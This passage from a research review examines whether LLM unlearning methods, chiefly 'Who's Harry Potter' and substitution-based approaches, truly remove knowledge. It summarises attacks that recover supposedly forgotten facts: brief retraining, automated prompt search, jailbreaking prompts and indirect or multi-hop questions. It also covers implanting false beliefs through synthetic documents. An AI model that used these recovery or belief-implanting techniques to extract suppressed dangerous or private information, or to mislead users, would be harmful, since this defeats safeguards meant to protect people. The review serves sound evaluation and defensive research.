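Lynch and colleagues suggest that the WHP model did well on two-option questions partly because replying "A" or "B" requires no Harry Potter vocabulary. That can't explain its short-answer results, because there the model had to write words such as "Hedwig". They also suggest that the method trained the model on running text and its effect may not have carried over to answering questions, which could explain the results in both formats. The WHP model's small lead on short answers isn't good evidence of a gain in knowledge, because it could come from chance or from a change in how the model phrases its replies.

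Gandikota and colleagues' four-option test of the released weights supports the same conclusion. With the corresponding correction for guessing, the share of known answers fell from about 55% in Llama-2 to 45% in the WHP model. The model did lose some knowledge, but not much compared with the drop of at least 77% in its Familiarity.

Eldan and Russinovich could still defend their narrower claim that the original model knew the books very thoroughly and that only encyclopaedia-level facts remained after unlearning. Questions written by GPT-4 are probably about the better-known facts, such as the name of the owl, and the hard version changes only the false options. The trivia results therefore don't show whether the WHP model kept details that only a reader of the novels would know. Testing this would require questions about minor scenes that summaries leave out.

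### What the probes found

A model may also hold information that it doesn't use in its answers. To look for it, Lynch and colleagues trained linear probes. A linear probe takes the list of numbers, *h*, that one layer produces at a token, gives each number a weight and adds up the results to predict which option is correct:

$$P(\text{A is correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* on questions with known answers, and leaves the language model unchanged. Lynch and colleagues trained one probe per layer at the last token of the question, on both the WHP model and Llama-2.

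On the easy questions, the probes were about as accurate on the WHP model as on Llama-2. On the hard questions, the gap was noticeable but fairly small. In all cases, the probes were more accurate than Llama-2's own answers.

If a probe works on new questions, the activations contain, in a simple form, information that separates right options from wrong ones. Fine-tuning didn't erase that information from the WHP model. But the result doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes, or that someone who sees only its replies could obtain it.

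A probe could also succeed without the model remembering the books. If a question about the owl offers "Hedwig" and "Steven", for example, the probe could rely on having learned that the correct option usually sounds more like a name from a fantasy novel. A model that had never read the books might represent that difference too. This shortcut would work best on the easy questions, where the two models looked most alike. It could also explain why the probes were more accurate than Llama-2's own answers, since the probes had trained on labelled examples of the same kind of question.

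Lynch and colleagues also used a probe that looks for a direction in the activations that gives consistent probabilities to the two opposite answers. It uses labelled answers only to determine which end of that direction means "correct". On easy questions, this probe could also exceed Llama-2's own accuracy, but the results for the WHP model varied more from layer to layer. On hard questions, it barely matched the accuracy of each model's own answers, so the evidence for extensive hidden knowledge is weaker for difficult facts than for easy ones. Running the same probes on a model trained without the books would show how much of their accuracy comes from general cues.

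### Training on a few pages

Lynch and colleagues next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. They trained the WHP model and Llama-2 on five-sentence excerpts from the first three books, using 800 sentences (about 1% of the series) in one experiment and 8,000 (about 10%) in another. They trained only small adapters on a single graphics card, to imitate an attacker with little computing power. With 8,000 sentences, the WHP model's Familiarity came close to that of Llama-2 before fine-tuning. It did not catch up with the fine-tuned Llama-2 in either experiment.

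It's hard to tell how much of this knowledge was already in the model. The test prompts cover all seven books and the training excerpts only three, so the excerpts didn't contain everything in the test. But the main characters and places recur throughout the series. A model that had just learned the names "Ron", "Dumbledore" and "Gryffindor" could use them to complete a prompt from the last book and get full marks. The experiment needed a third model, one that had never trained on the books, to show how high a Familiarity score the 8,000 sentences alone can produce. Deeb and Roger's later design avoids the problem by retraining on facts unrelated to those in the test.

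Other unlearning methods are also easy to reverse. Sheshadri and colleagues tested suppression methods on dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained each model repeatedly on two examples from the forget set. On average, this closed about 75% of the gap between the unlearned and original models. A model can hardly learn the answers to a broad exam from two passages, so this is better evidence of surviving knowledge than the Harry Potter experiment, though the methods and material differ.

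### Losses in related subjects

For the last test, Lynch and colleagues wrote 244 prompts on subjects close to Harry Potter: English mythology, *Dungeons and Dragons*, the making of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*. Eldan and Russinovich hadn't tested neighbouring subjects. The WHP model's Familiarity was lower than Llama-2's on four of the five subjects and no different on the fifth.

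The losses that Lynch and colleagues single out include lower scores for English mythology and film production. Knowledge of the films could belong to the forget set if a developer wanted to remove everything about Harry Potter, but mythology clearly couldn't. The mythology score probably fell because the model was trained on replacements in thousands of passages about spells, castles and magical creatures.

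However, their own criticism of Familiarity applies here too. The model might score lower because it avoids distinctive fantasy names, even if it still remembers the myths. Trivia questions about the same subjects would help distinguish lost knowledge from a change in vocabulary. Each subject also has only 45 to 50 prompts, so a single completion with full marks changes the score by about 0.02.

### What re-implementations add

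No test on the WHP model could include an exact retain model. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built one for a different model, ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data didn't contain the Harry Potter novels. They fine-tuned one copy on the novels and on articles from a fan encyclopaedia, and another, the retain model, on the encyclopaedia alone. They then tried to make the first copy forget the novels with eight methods, including one they call WHP.

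Their version uses only the reinforced model. It subtracts probabilities instead of logits as the model writes, without name changes or training on replacement labels. In the table, copying is the overlap between the model's continuation of a passage and the real text. The next two columns score answers to questions about the novels and about the encyclopaedia, also by overlap.

| Model | Copying | Answers about novels | Answers about encyclopaedia |
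|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| After subtraction | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Retain model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

Subtraction removed 96% of the excess copying but only 12% of the excess knowledge. Extra training on a passage mainly raises the probability of its exact words, so subtracting that change is likely to disrupt recitation more than question answering. A copyright holder worried about long quotations might be fairly satisfied with this result, but anyone who wanted the model to forget the story wouldn't be.

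Lee and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect that the novels had been in the training data. They scored models by comparing their results on Shi and colleagues' measure with the retain model's, so a perfect score is zero, and they accepted anything within 5 points of it. Subtraction moved the score from −57.5 to 56.5, so the novels went from looking too familiar to looking too unfamiliar by about the same amount.

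The same procedure behaved differently on BBC news articles. The score for questions about the forget set fell from 63.9 to 21.2, below the retain model's 33.1, but the score for retained articles also fell, from 55.2 to 28.3. The low forget-set score is less impressive because the model lost about half of its score on the material it should keep. These results can't be transferred to the WHP model, but they agree with the original ablation, in which the reinforced model achieved little on Harry Potter without the name changes.

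Sheshadri and colleagues' version is closer to the original because it trains on text with the names replaced. It held up better against changed prompts than the released weights did in the earlier tests. Its Familiarity was 0.044 on ordinary prompts, 0.059 with a jailbreaking prompt, 0.071 with a summary of the series and 0.037 with lines from the first book.

They also tried to strengthen the method by adding a penalty on the original Harry Potter text, but this didn't clearly help. With a summary in the prompt, the score was 0.116, higher than without the penalty. They then added latent adversarial training, in which an attacker alters the model's internal activations during training to bring out the original text, and the model learns to resist. This cut the score with a summary to 0.039, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. They measured forgetting of Harry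 Potter only by Familiarity, so their results don't show whether the stronger version would also fail to answer trivia questions.

In 2025, To and Le applied the method to four base models and measured the share of prompts that drew at least one correct reference to the books. For this, they replaced the unreliable grading instructions and used a stronger grader, which made no errors on their 50 check questions. They then used an automated search to find inputs that would make the unlearned models reveal more.

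| Base model | Original model | Unlearned | Unlearned, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |

The version based on Llama-2-7B, the closest to the WHP model, leaked less than the other two Llama models. Those two knew more about Harry Potter to begin with and leaked far more, even before the search. A method that appears to work on Llama-2-7B may therefore work much less well on a model that knows more about the target, and the original experiments included no larger model.

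The last column has no proper baseline, because To and Le don't report post-search rates for the original models or for a model that had never trained on the books. Some of the references may therefore come from the search and not from memory. The first row gives a reason for caution, because the original OPT-2.7B made no references on ordinary prompts, yet its unlearned version made some after the search.

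## What leaks when the question is indirect?

To and Le needed an automated search to make their unlearned version of Llama-2-7B mention Harry Potter. Sometimes an ordinary question can draw out the forgotten fact, if it asks in a way the training didn't cover. Suppose a model has learned that an invented author, Mara Dell, was born in Kuwait City, and a developer trains it to answer "Lima" instead. A user could still ask about her birthplace indirectly in several ways.

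| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | Where was Mara Dell born? |
| Reversed | Which author was born in Kuwait City? |
| Two-hop | What is the currency of the country where Mara Dell was born? |
| By description | Where was the author of *The Salt Ledger* born? |
| Answerable from retained facts | Where was Mara Dell's twin brother born? |

A reversed question gives the old answer and asks for the person. A two-hop question needs two facts, here the forgotten birthplace and the retained fact that Kuwait uses the dinar. A question by description leaves out the name that appeared throughout the training data. The last question doesn't need the forgotten fact, because the model may have learned the brother's birthplace separately. Anyone who knows that they are twins can then work out hers.

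Answers to indirect questions may reveal the original birthplace, all reflect the substitute, or contradict one another.

| Question | Original surfaces | Substitute used consistently | Answers contradict one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Mara Dell born? | Lima | Lima | Lima |
| What is her nationality? | Kuwaiti | Peruvian | Peruvian |
| What was her first language? | Arabic | Spanish | French |
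| Was she born north or south of the equator? | North | South | North |
| Which author was born in Kuwait City? | Mara Dell | Somebody else, or "I don't know" | Mara Dell |

A test with only the direct question would give all three models the same score. In the first column, a user could guess Kuwait City from "Kuwaiti" and "Arabic" without asking the reversed question.

The rows aren't equally good evidence, though. Only the hemisphere follows from the birthplace with certainty, since a woman born in Lima can be a Kuwaiti citizen who grew up speaking Arabic. But the hemisphere question has only two possible answers, so a model that guesses at random will get it right about half the time. And if the forget set covers only her birthplace, her nationality belongs to the retain set and "Kuwaiti" is the correct answer. A retain model trained on her nationality might well guess Kuwait City as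 her birthplace.

Real models have produced the first and third outcomes even when testers only reworded the question. *Erasing Without Remembering* gives examples for Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an author in the TOFU benchmark who writes French literature. A model combined with Ji and colleagues' assistant first named travelogues as his genre, then gave the true answer when the question was reworded. A model trained with the paper's own method, which uses predictions made after disturbing the person's name, answered erotica and then mythology. The paper counts this as a success because neither answer is true, but a user who asked both questions would know that at least one answer was unreliable.

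### The leaks that Eldan and Russinovich found

Both leaks that Eldan and Russinovich reported in the WHP model came from indirect prompts. Their published examples also include three prompts that describe something from the novels but got harmless answers.

| Prompt describes | Original Llama-2 | WHP model |
|---|---|---|
| Special transport for wizards in need | Knight Bus | Magic Express |
| What Harry sees in an ornate mirror | His parents | His own soul |
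| The goblins' building in Diagon Alley | Gringotts Wizarding Bank | The Academy of Magic |
| Famous fictional schools | Hogwarts | Hogwarts, from the "Harry Hex" series |
| The insult for people with non-magical parents | Mudblood | Mudblood |

The first three prompts read like sentences from a novel. In one, a wizard stranded in London raises his wand, hoping to attract attention. The two that produced leaks read more like a quiz question and a glossary entry.

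This difference is consistent with how the method trains the model. Because the inputs are the original passages with the characters' names left in, the model learns to avoid "Hogwarts" after the kind of text that precedes it in the forget set. The prompt about fictional schools contains no characters or scenes from the books. It relies on the link between Hogwarts and the category of fictional schools, which training on the novels is unlikely to change because nobody in them thinks of Hogwarts as fictional.

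The "Harry Hex" answer suggests that training changed some links and missed others. The model still connected fictional schools with Hogwarts, but it no longer connected Hogwarts with the right series. Its answer therefore contradicts itself by combining a real fact with an invented one.

"Mudblood" is harder to explain this way. The forget set included a million tokens of discussions and encyclopaedia-style entries, which may well have defined the word. If the dictionary of replacement names lacked it, the original model would still have predicted "Mudblood" from the altered text, and that prediction could have become the training label. Subtracting the reinforced model's logits would have helped little if the original model was already nearly certain.

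Five examples are too few to establish that prose style makes the difference, and the WHP model gave harmless answers to some plain questions, such as "Who is Harry Potter?" But that question contains the name that the training text repeats most often. An easy test of the explanation would be to write the same descriptions as narrative and as quiz questions, each with and without a character's name.

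### Questions that need an extra step

*Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a forgotten fact is one step in a longer question. In its example, Elon Musk asks a developer to remove his personal information. The model should then fail to name the head of Tesla or to answer "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?"

They took their questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark for editing facts in language models that links Wikidata facts into chains of two to four steps. In their main test, they made Llama-3.1-8B forget 523 single facts, then asked questions whose chains usually contained one of those facts. They used two suppression methods and one refusal method, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know". All three methods also trained on retained facts, because the models collapsed otherwise. The table shows how often the correct answer ranked first among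 the model's predictions.

| Training | Forgotten facts, direct | Chains with a forgotten fact | Retained facts, direct | Retained chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Reversed training (suppression) | 66.8% | 88.3% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Negative Preference Optimization (suppression) | 66.8% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| "I don't know", preference loss (refusal) | 65.4% | 90.3% | 94.6% | 95.4% |

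The drop in accuracy on retained questions gives an estimate of general damage. With Negative Preference Optimization, accuracy fell by 32 points on forgotten facts and by 4 or 5 on retained ones, so about 28 points of the drop were specific to the target. On the chains, accuracy fell by 8 points for forgotten facts and 3 for retained ones, a difference of about 5, so most of the forgetting disappeared when the question needed another step.

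The rankings overstate what a user would have seen, because the original model's written answers to these chains overlapped with the correct answers by only 29%. The overlap was still 29% after Negative Preference Optimization, so the written answers showed no sign of forgetting either.

A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the model used the forgotten fact. For example, the original model placed the French sports club Castres Olympique in the United Kingdom, but still answered "Europe" when asked for the continent of the club's home country. As with the question about Mara Dell's hemisphere, a model can answer a question about continents correctly from a wrong intermediate fact. A fairer test would use final questions for which likely wrong guesses lead to a different answer than the original fact does.

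Choi and colleagues propose a filter called MUNCH. GPT-4o splits the question into single steps, the original model answers each one, and the unlearned model is used to score how unlikely each answer is. If any answer scores as too unlikely, the system refuses to reply. On a model unlearned with Negative Preference Optimization, the filter cut the success rate on forgotten chains from 90.0% to 7.4%, but also cut the rate on retained chains from 95.4% to 86.2%. The developer has to keep the original model running, so the filter restricts access to the knowledge without removing it. It might work less well on a model trained only to raise the probability of "Lima", because that training can leave "Kuwait City" fairly likely.

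None of these results involve substitution, but *Erasing Without Remembering* compares methods related to it on three types of indirect question about real people and things. If a model has to forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, the reversed question asks for William's father. The alias question calls Charles "Charles Philip Arthur George", and the two-hop question asks for the birthday of Charles's son. The table gives the probability of the correct answer in Llama-2-7B and lists the methods related to substitution separately.

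| Method | Reversed | Alias | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Suppression and refusal* | | | |
| Reversed training | 70% | 83% | 91% |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 69% | 83% | 93% |
| "I don't know" | 64% | 85% | 93% |
| *Related to substitution* | | | |
| Subtracting a reinforced model | 86% | 84% | 95% |
| Subtracting Ji and colleagues' assistant | 55% | 81% | 68% |
| Training on predictions after disturbing the name | 57% | 80% | 70% |
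| *Reference* | | | |
| Retain model | 17% | 17% | 19% |

The paper labels the first substitution-related method "Who's Harry Potter", but this version, like Lee and colleagues', uses only the reinforced model, so its poor score is weak evidence about the full Harry Potter method. The other two substitution-related methods did better than suppression on reversed and two-hop questions. General damage to the models may partly explain this, since their utility scores on the two-hop set were 63 and 65, compared with 66 to 69 for the other methods in the table and 71 for the retain model.

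Most of the methods also removed very little knowledge even when the question was direct. On direct questions from TOFU's 5% split, reversed training left the true answers with a probability of 83% and subtracting the reinforced model left them with 81%, compared with 15% for the retain model. The learning rates were adjusted so that the methods kept similar general ability, which probably limited how much they removed. A method that fails on direct questions can be expected to fail on indirect ones, so the table doesn't show how much forgetting is lost when the question becomes indirect.

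The retain model has identical scores on the 96 reversed questions and the 73 alias questions, so at least one entry may be a copying error. Llama-2 had also trained on the benchmark's own data before unlearning. A probability above 90% on a two-hop question suggests that it had learned some of these answers directly and wouldn't need to combine two facts to produce them.

The extra step might bring a forgotten fact back because a model can look up an intermediate fact without writing it. *Erasing Without Remembering* tracked the first token of the correct answer through the layers of a model after reversed training, and found that its rank rose quickly in the middle layers. If the fact is still available there, later layers might use it for the next step even though the model no longer gives it as an answer. Reversed training is a suppression method, so this result does not show whether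 substitution would replace "Kuwait City" with "Lima" in those layers.

### Facts that follow from other facts

In the test by Choi and colleagues, the model has to use the forgotten fact itself. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, consider facts that a user could work out from other answers. Suppose a model has to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still reveals that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, the user can infer the rest. (In real families the inference could fail, because Wyatt might be Camila's stepson.)

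Let *K* be the facts the model knew before unlearning, *U* the facts it lost, and *R* a set of rules such as the one about husbands and fathers. Wu and colleagues write Ω for everything that follows from a set of facts under the rules. They say that a model has deeply unlearned a target *k* if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R)$$

In words, nobody can derive the target from what remains. There are usually several ways to achieve this. In the example, the model must lose the target and either the fact about Camila's husband or the one about Wyatt's father. Each of these pairs is a minimal set, written *U*\*, because keeping either member would make the target available again. The researchers measure progress by recall, the largest share of any minimal set that the model has lost:

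$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

If the model loses only the target, recall is 0.5, even though the user can still work out the answer. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the chosen minimal set that the model retains.

For the test, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, then tried to remove each of 55 family relationships separately. The table shows average accuracy on the other facts when recall is at least 0.8. "Weight subtraction" trains a copy of the model on the target fact and subtracts the resulting change from the original model's parameters.

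| Model | Reversed training | Negative Preference Optimization | Weight subtraction | Subtracting a reinforced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, 0.77, the model loses about 160 of the roughly 700 facts to protect one. Reversed training could remove the target alone without much loss, so the damage came from removing the supporting facts. A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard, because the target can still be derived when only part of a minimal set is lost, unless the model happens to lose some other fact that the derivation needs.

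The last column again tests subtraction without replacement names or generic labels. Wu and colleagues attribute its very low figures to recall, which stopped rising at a low level even when they set the strength α to 100 million. The figures therefore don't mean that the method always destroyed most of the other facts. Because of the ReLU, it can lower only those answers that became more probable in the reinforced model. The format probably made this worse. Every family question has an answer such as "child" or "husband", so training on one "child" answer may make "child" more likely everywhere and "husband" less likely. The subtraction would then have no effect on "husband".

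This kind of leak isn't necessarily a failure by the usual definition of unlearning. If the facts about Xavier Ross belong to the retain set, a model trained only on that set would learn them too, and a user could derive the same conclusion from its answers. Deep unlearning therefore requires more than retraining would achieve. I think it is better to treat this as a problem of choosing the forget set, because a developer who promises to remove a family relationship has to decide which other relationships reveal it.

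Later work tries to base that choice on what each model knows. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a tester questions the model to build a network of facts related to the target, and a powerful language model then tries to infer the missing fact from that network. The method also accounts for the tested model's confidence in each fact, since an uncertain fact supports a weaker inference. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses such a network to choose what to remove. Its method, DUMIC, looks for a minimal set of facts whose removal breaks every confirmed route to the target. The paper reports that targets can still be reliably inferred if the supporting facts stay, and that removing supporting facts without limit severely damages the model.

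DUMIC can work with existing unlearning methods, but substitution would introduce contradictions. If the developer replaces "child" with "nephew" for Wyatt, the retained facts about Xavier contradict the replacement. Each supporting fact on the cut would then need its own replacement, and those replacements would have to agree. A refusal avoids this because "I don't know" doesn't contradict the model's other answers. Qiu and colleagues point to such links between facts when they describe forgetting a whole person as harder than forgetting separate texts.

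### The same fact in another format

A question can also be put in a different format without requiring any extra facts. Ye and colleagues, who devised the method that redirects Stephen King to Donald Trump, tested the effect of format in 2025 with a benchmark called ORT. It covers 200 famous people and uses four formats: plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions the model must answer letter by letter. The multiple-choice questions test the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the letter-by-letter questions test the same facts as the plain ones.

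The last two formats change the tokens that the model has to write. Training may make "1947" less likely after "Stephen King was born in", but the model can answer a multiple-choice question by writing only "A". Spelling out a word uses tokens that the training never targeted. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama-3-8B, as a percentage of its original value.

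| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed training (suppression) | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| Negative Preference Optimization (suppression) | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| "I don't know", likelihood (refusal) | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| "I don't know", preference loss (refusal) | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Redirection to another person (substitution) | 71% | 60% | 25% | 29% |

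Refusal depended most on the format. It worked best on plain questions, which look most like its training data, and hardly affected multiple choice. Suppression, which used ordinary text, worked about equally well on questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts, but lost much of its effect when the answer used different tokens. Redirection had the largest effect in all four formats. It also did the least damage to retained knowledge in every format except multiple choice, lowering scores by at most 8%. In multiple choice, it lowered the score for retained facts by 3%, compared with 1% for the preference loss.

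Redirection changes how the model represents King's name instead of training it on particular answers, which may explain why it carries over better. But its effect was still uneven, at 71% on plain questions and 25% on multiple choice. Some of that gap comes from how multiple choice is measured. If each question has four options, a model with no knowledge would give the right one a probability of about 25%, so the largest meaningful fall is 65%. On that assumption, redirection achieved 38% of the possible fall and reversed training achieved 31%.

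The results for Mistral-7B are less clear. Negative Preference Optimization lowered the letter-by-letter score by 80%, but it also lowered the score for retained people by 72%, so the model had mostly lost the ability to do the task. On fill-in-the-blank questions, it beat redirection 55% to 45%, but again did much more damage to retained knowledge. Redirection therefore looks better overall, though not in every comparison.

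In a multiple-choice question, the replacement answer may not be among the options. If the question about Mara Dell offers Kuwait City, Oslo, Seoul and Nairobi, a model trained to say "Lima" can't choose it, and any remaining preference for Kuwait City will decide the answer. Testers could ask each question twice, once with the replacement among the options and once without it. A model that chooses Lima in the first version and Kuwait City in the second has learned the new answer without losing the old one.

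### Can a model reason from the substitute?

To use the substitute "Lima" consistently, the model must repeat it and also infer what follows from it, such as Peruvian nationality or a birthplace in the southern hemisphere. Research on synthetic document fine-tuning offers some evidence that this is possible. In this method, a language model writes many documents that assume a false claim is true, and the developer trains a model on them. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a 2025 Anthropic study, lists unlearning among the possible uses, where the developer teaches a model false information about a dangerous subject to overwrite what it knows.

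The study treats a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with it. The evaluations suggested that the method could insert all but the most implausible claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a more demanding test with three parts:

- Does the new fact affect answers to related questions, including rough estimates that are several logical steps away?
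- Does it survive if a user challenges it or asks the model to examine it critically?
- Do linear probes find that the model represents it in the same way as facts it learned normally?

The first part is closest to the table about Mara Dell. A tester could ask how far she would have to travel from her birthplace to a book festival in Kuwait City, which a memorised reply of "Lima" wouldn't answer. A model that reasons from Lima should estimate about 14,000 kilometres, while one that still relies on the original fact might answer that the festival is in her home town.

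Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic documents often implanted facts that behaved much like genuine knowledge. Prompting and mechanistic editing, which changes selected parameters directly, didn't implant them deeply. Even with synthetic documents, claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were fragile, and the models represented them differently from genuine facts.

These results suggest that a model could learn a consistent substitute for Mara Dell's birthplace. Nothing in general knowledge rules out an author being born in Lima. The documents could describe her Peruvian childhood, Spanish-speaking parents and first school, so the model would learn the consequences along with the fact. Teaching a model that Kuwait City is in the southern hemisphere would be much harder. For a famous person, the difficulty probably lies in between, because the model has learned many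 related facts that support the original birthplace. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* investigates experimentally whether a claim resists change more if the model already considers it unlikely or likely. It also examines whether a new claim changes related beliefs, for instance whether learning that astronomers found a new planet in 2025 makes a model expect new astronomy textbooks the following year.

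The results apply less well to methods that train on short answers. AltPO's alternative answers might place Mara Dell in Lima, Oslo and Seoul without including any facts that would follow from each location. Such training does little to teach a model to connect any of these cities with her language or nationality. The single false biographies in the 2026 paper on counterfactual training are more like synthetic documents, because hundreds of passages repeat one consistent set of facts.

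The depth of redirection's effects is harder to judge. The method edits a single matrix with techniques from mechanistic editing, which is a reason to suspect that its effects are shallow. But it also points the model to a real person about whom the model has learned many consistent facts. That would explain why the model in which Stephen King was redirected to Donald Trump placed King's childhood home in Queens, where Trump grew up. Testing the redirected model with estimation questions and direct challenges would show whether the new identity persists beyond simple questions.

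Even a deeply implanted substitute wouldn't prove that the original was gone. The tests by Slocum and colleagues measure whether a model treats the new fact as true, but unlearning also requires that nobody can recover the old one. A model could reason correctly from the substitute, Lima, and still return to the original answer, Kuwait City, after a little retraining. A tester could check for this by combining Slocum and colleagues' questions with Deeb and Roger's retraining attack.

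The two lines of research also have different goals. A retain model trained without text about Mara Dell would have no basis for favoring Lima, let alone for repeating that answer when a user objects. A developer trying to remove dangerous technical knowledge may accept that difference if the false information stops people from causing harm. But when a person has asked a company to erase her data, achieving the same result would leave a model that answers every related question from a detailed false biography of her.

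## What does training on replacements do to the rest of the model?

Replacing what a model says about one person can change its answers about other people and unrelated subjects. Ye and colleagues measured these side effects in their May 2026 preprint on counterfactual training. They used seven methods, including AltPO, to make Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B forget the famous people in the RWKU benchmark.

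### How much other knowledge does the model lose?

A developer can make a model forget anything by damaging it badly enough, so lower accuracy on the forget set means little by itself. Ye and colleagues therefore define the Retain Cost as the accuracy lost on retained knowledge divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f} = \frac{\text{retained accuracy before} - \text{retained accuracy after}}{\text{forget accuracy before} - \text{forget accuracy after}}$$

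Plain counterfactual tuning trains the model on false passages with the likelihood loss. In Llama-3, it lowered accuracy on the forget set by 29.9 points, from 92.3% to 62.4%, and accuracy on retained knowledge by 38.9 points, from 92.1% to 53.2%. The Retain Cost is the ratio of the second drop to the first, 38.9/29.9, or 1.30.

| Training | Forget set, Llama-3 | Retained knowledge, Llama-3 | Retain Cost, Llama-3 | Retain Cost, Mistral |
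|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.1% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent (reversed training) | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| "I don't know", likelihood | 51.7% | 74.1% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know", preference loss | 45.2% | 68.9% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| False passages, preference loss | 36.8% | 41.0% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
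| False passages, likelihood | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 | 1.60 |

A method that damaged all knowledge evenly would have a Retain Cost of about 1, so plain counterfactual tuning did worse than indiscriminate damage. AltPO was selective, but it still cost about twice as much as gradient ascent on Llama-3. (For the refusal method with a preference loss, the accuracies in the table imply a cost of 0.49, not the published 0.54. The ranking doesn't change.)

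The ratio can exaggerate differences between methods, because dividing by a small amount of forgetting inflates it, and plain counterfactual tuning caused the least forgetting. Comparing methods that caused similar amounts of forgetting is safer. In Llama-3, forget accuracy was 35% and retained accuracy 73% after Negative Preference Optimization, compared with 37% and 41% after preference training on false passages. In Mistral, forget accuracy was 26% and retained accuracy 58% after gradient ascent, compared with 28% and 46% after AltPO. The replacement method reduced retained accuracy more in both comparisons, by 32 points for training on false passages and 12 points for AltPO.

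Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, when they introduced RWKU. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to forget one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. Gradient ascent and preference training on false passages both lowered the forget score from 79.6 to 41.9. Gradient ascent lowered the score for neighbouring knowledge from 90.7 to 79.0, a Retain Cost of 0.31. Preference training lowered it to 55.2, a Retain Cost of 0.94. These costs are very close to the 2026 figures, but Ye and colleagues used the same benchmark and built on the same code, so the agreement doesn't show that the pattern holds elsewhere.

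The retained questions are also closer to the target than Ye and colleagues' term "unrelated" suggests. Their number matches the number of RWKU's probes of neighbouring knowledge. For example, a model that forgets Stephen King should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*. Training on a false biography of King could easily disrupt that answer without affecting what the model knows about chemistry. Lynch and colleagues found that the Harry Potter model scored lower on English mythology, which may be a similar local effect.

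But Jin and colleagues also found damage on questions unrelated to the target. Full fine-tuning on false passages about a single person cut the score on TriviaQA, a general test of factual recall, from 53.5 to 25.8, while gradient ascent cut it only to 52.5. On a broad multiple-choice exam, training on the false passages lowered the score only from 65.7 to 64.1. The model could still recognise correct answers among given options but wrote far fewer of them itself. That looks more like a habit of inventing answers than a loss of knowledge, though the two tests also use different questions.

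The TriviaQA result depended on the model and on how heavily Jin and colleagues trained it. The smaller Phi-3 Mini scored 15.1 before and after training, but it had little factual recall to lose. When they trained only small adapters in Llama-3, the TriviaQA score rose slightly, to 55.5, but the forget score fell by only 10 points. Ye and colleagues also used adapters, but their training caused much more forgetting and much more damage.

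### Does the model invent more answers?

Ye and colleagues attribute part of the damage to hallucination spillover, a rise in invented answers on unrelated subjects after training on false ones. If *f*<sub>0</sub> is the original model and *f* the unlearned one, they say that spillover occurs when

$$P\big(f(q) \neq a^*\big) > P\big(f_0(q) \neq a^*\big)$$

for questions *q* outside the forget set with correct answers *a*\*. They want to distinguish this from ordinary forgetting, but the formula doesn't do so. A model that replied with gibberish or "I don't know" would also satisfy it. To detect invention, a test has to look at the kind of wrong answer the model gives.

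For this they use HaluEval, a benchmark of true and hallucinated text, and report a non-hallucination rate *R*, where higher is better. The Hallucination Cost is the fall in *R* divided by the fall in forget accuracy:

$$C_h = \frac{R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}}{\Delta_f}$$

For AltPO on Llama-3, *R* fell from 0.708 to 0.454 while forget accuracy fell by 0.64, so the cost is about 0.40.

| Training | *R*, Llama-3 | Hallucination Cost, Llama-3 | *R*, Mistral | Hallucination Cost, Mistral |
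|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.708 | – | 0.819 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.11 | 0.772 | 0.09 |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 0.662 | 0.08 | 0.795 | 0.07 |
| "I don't know", likelihood | 0.851 | −0.35 | 0.764 | 0.11 |
| "I don't know", preference loss | 0.918 | −0.44 | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.566 | 0.49 |
| False passages, preference loss | 0.449 | 0.50 | 0.335 | 0.97 |
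| False passages, likelihood | 0.382 | 1.24 | 0.706 | 0.77 |

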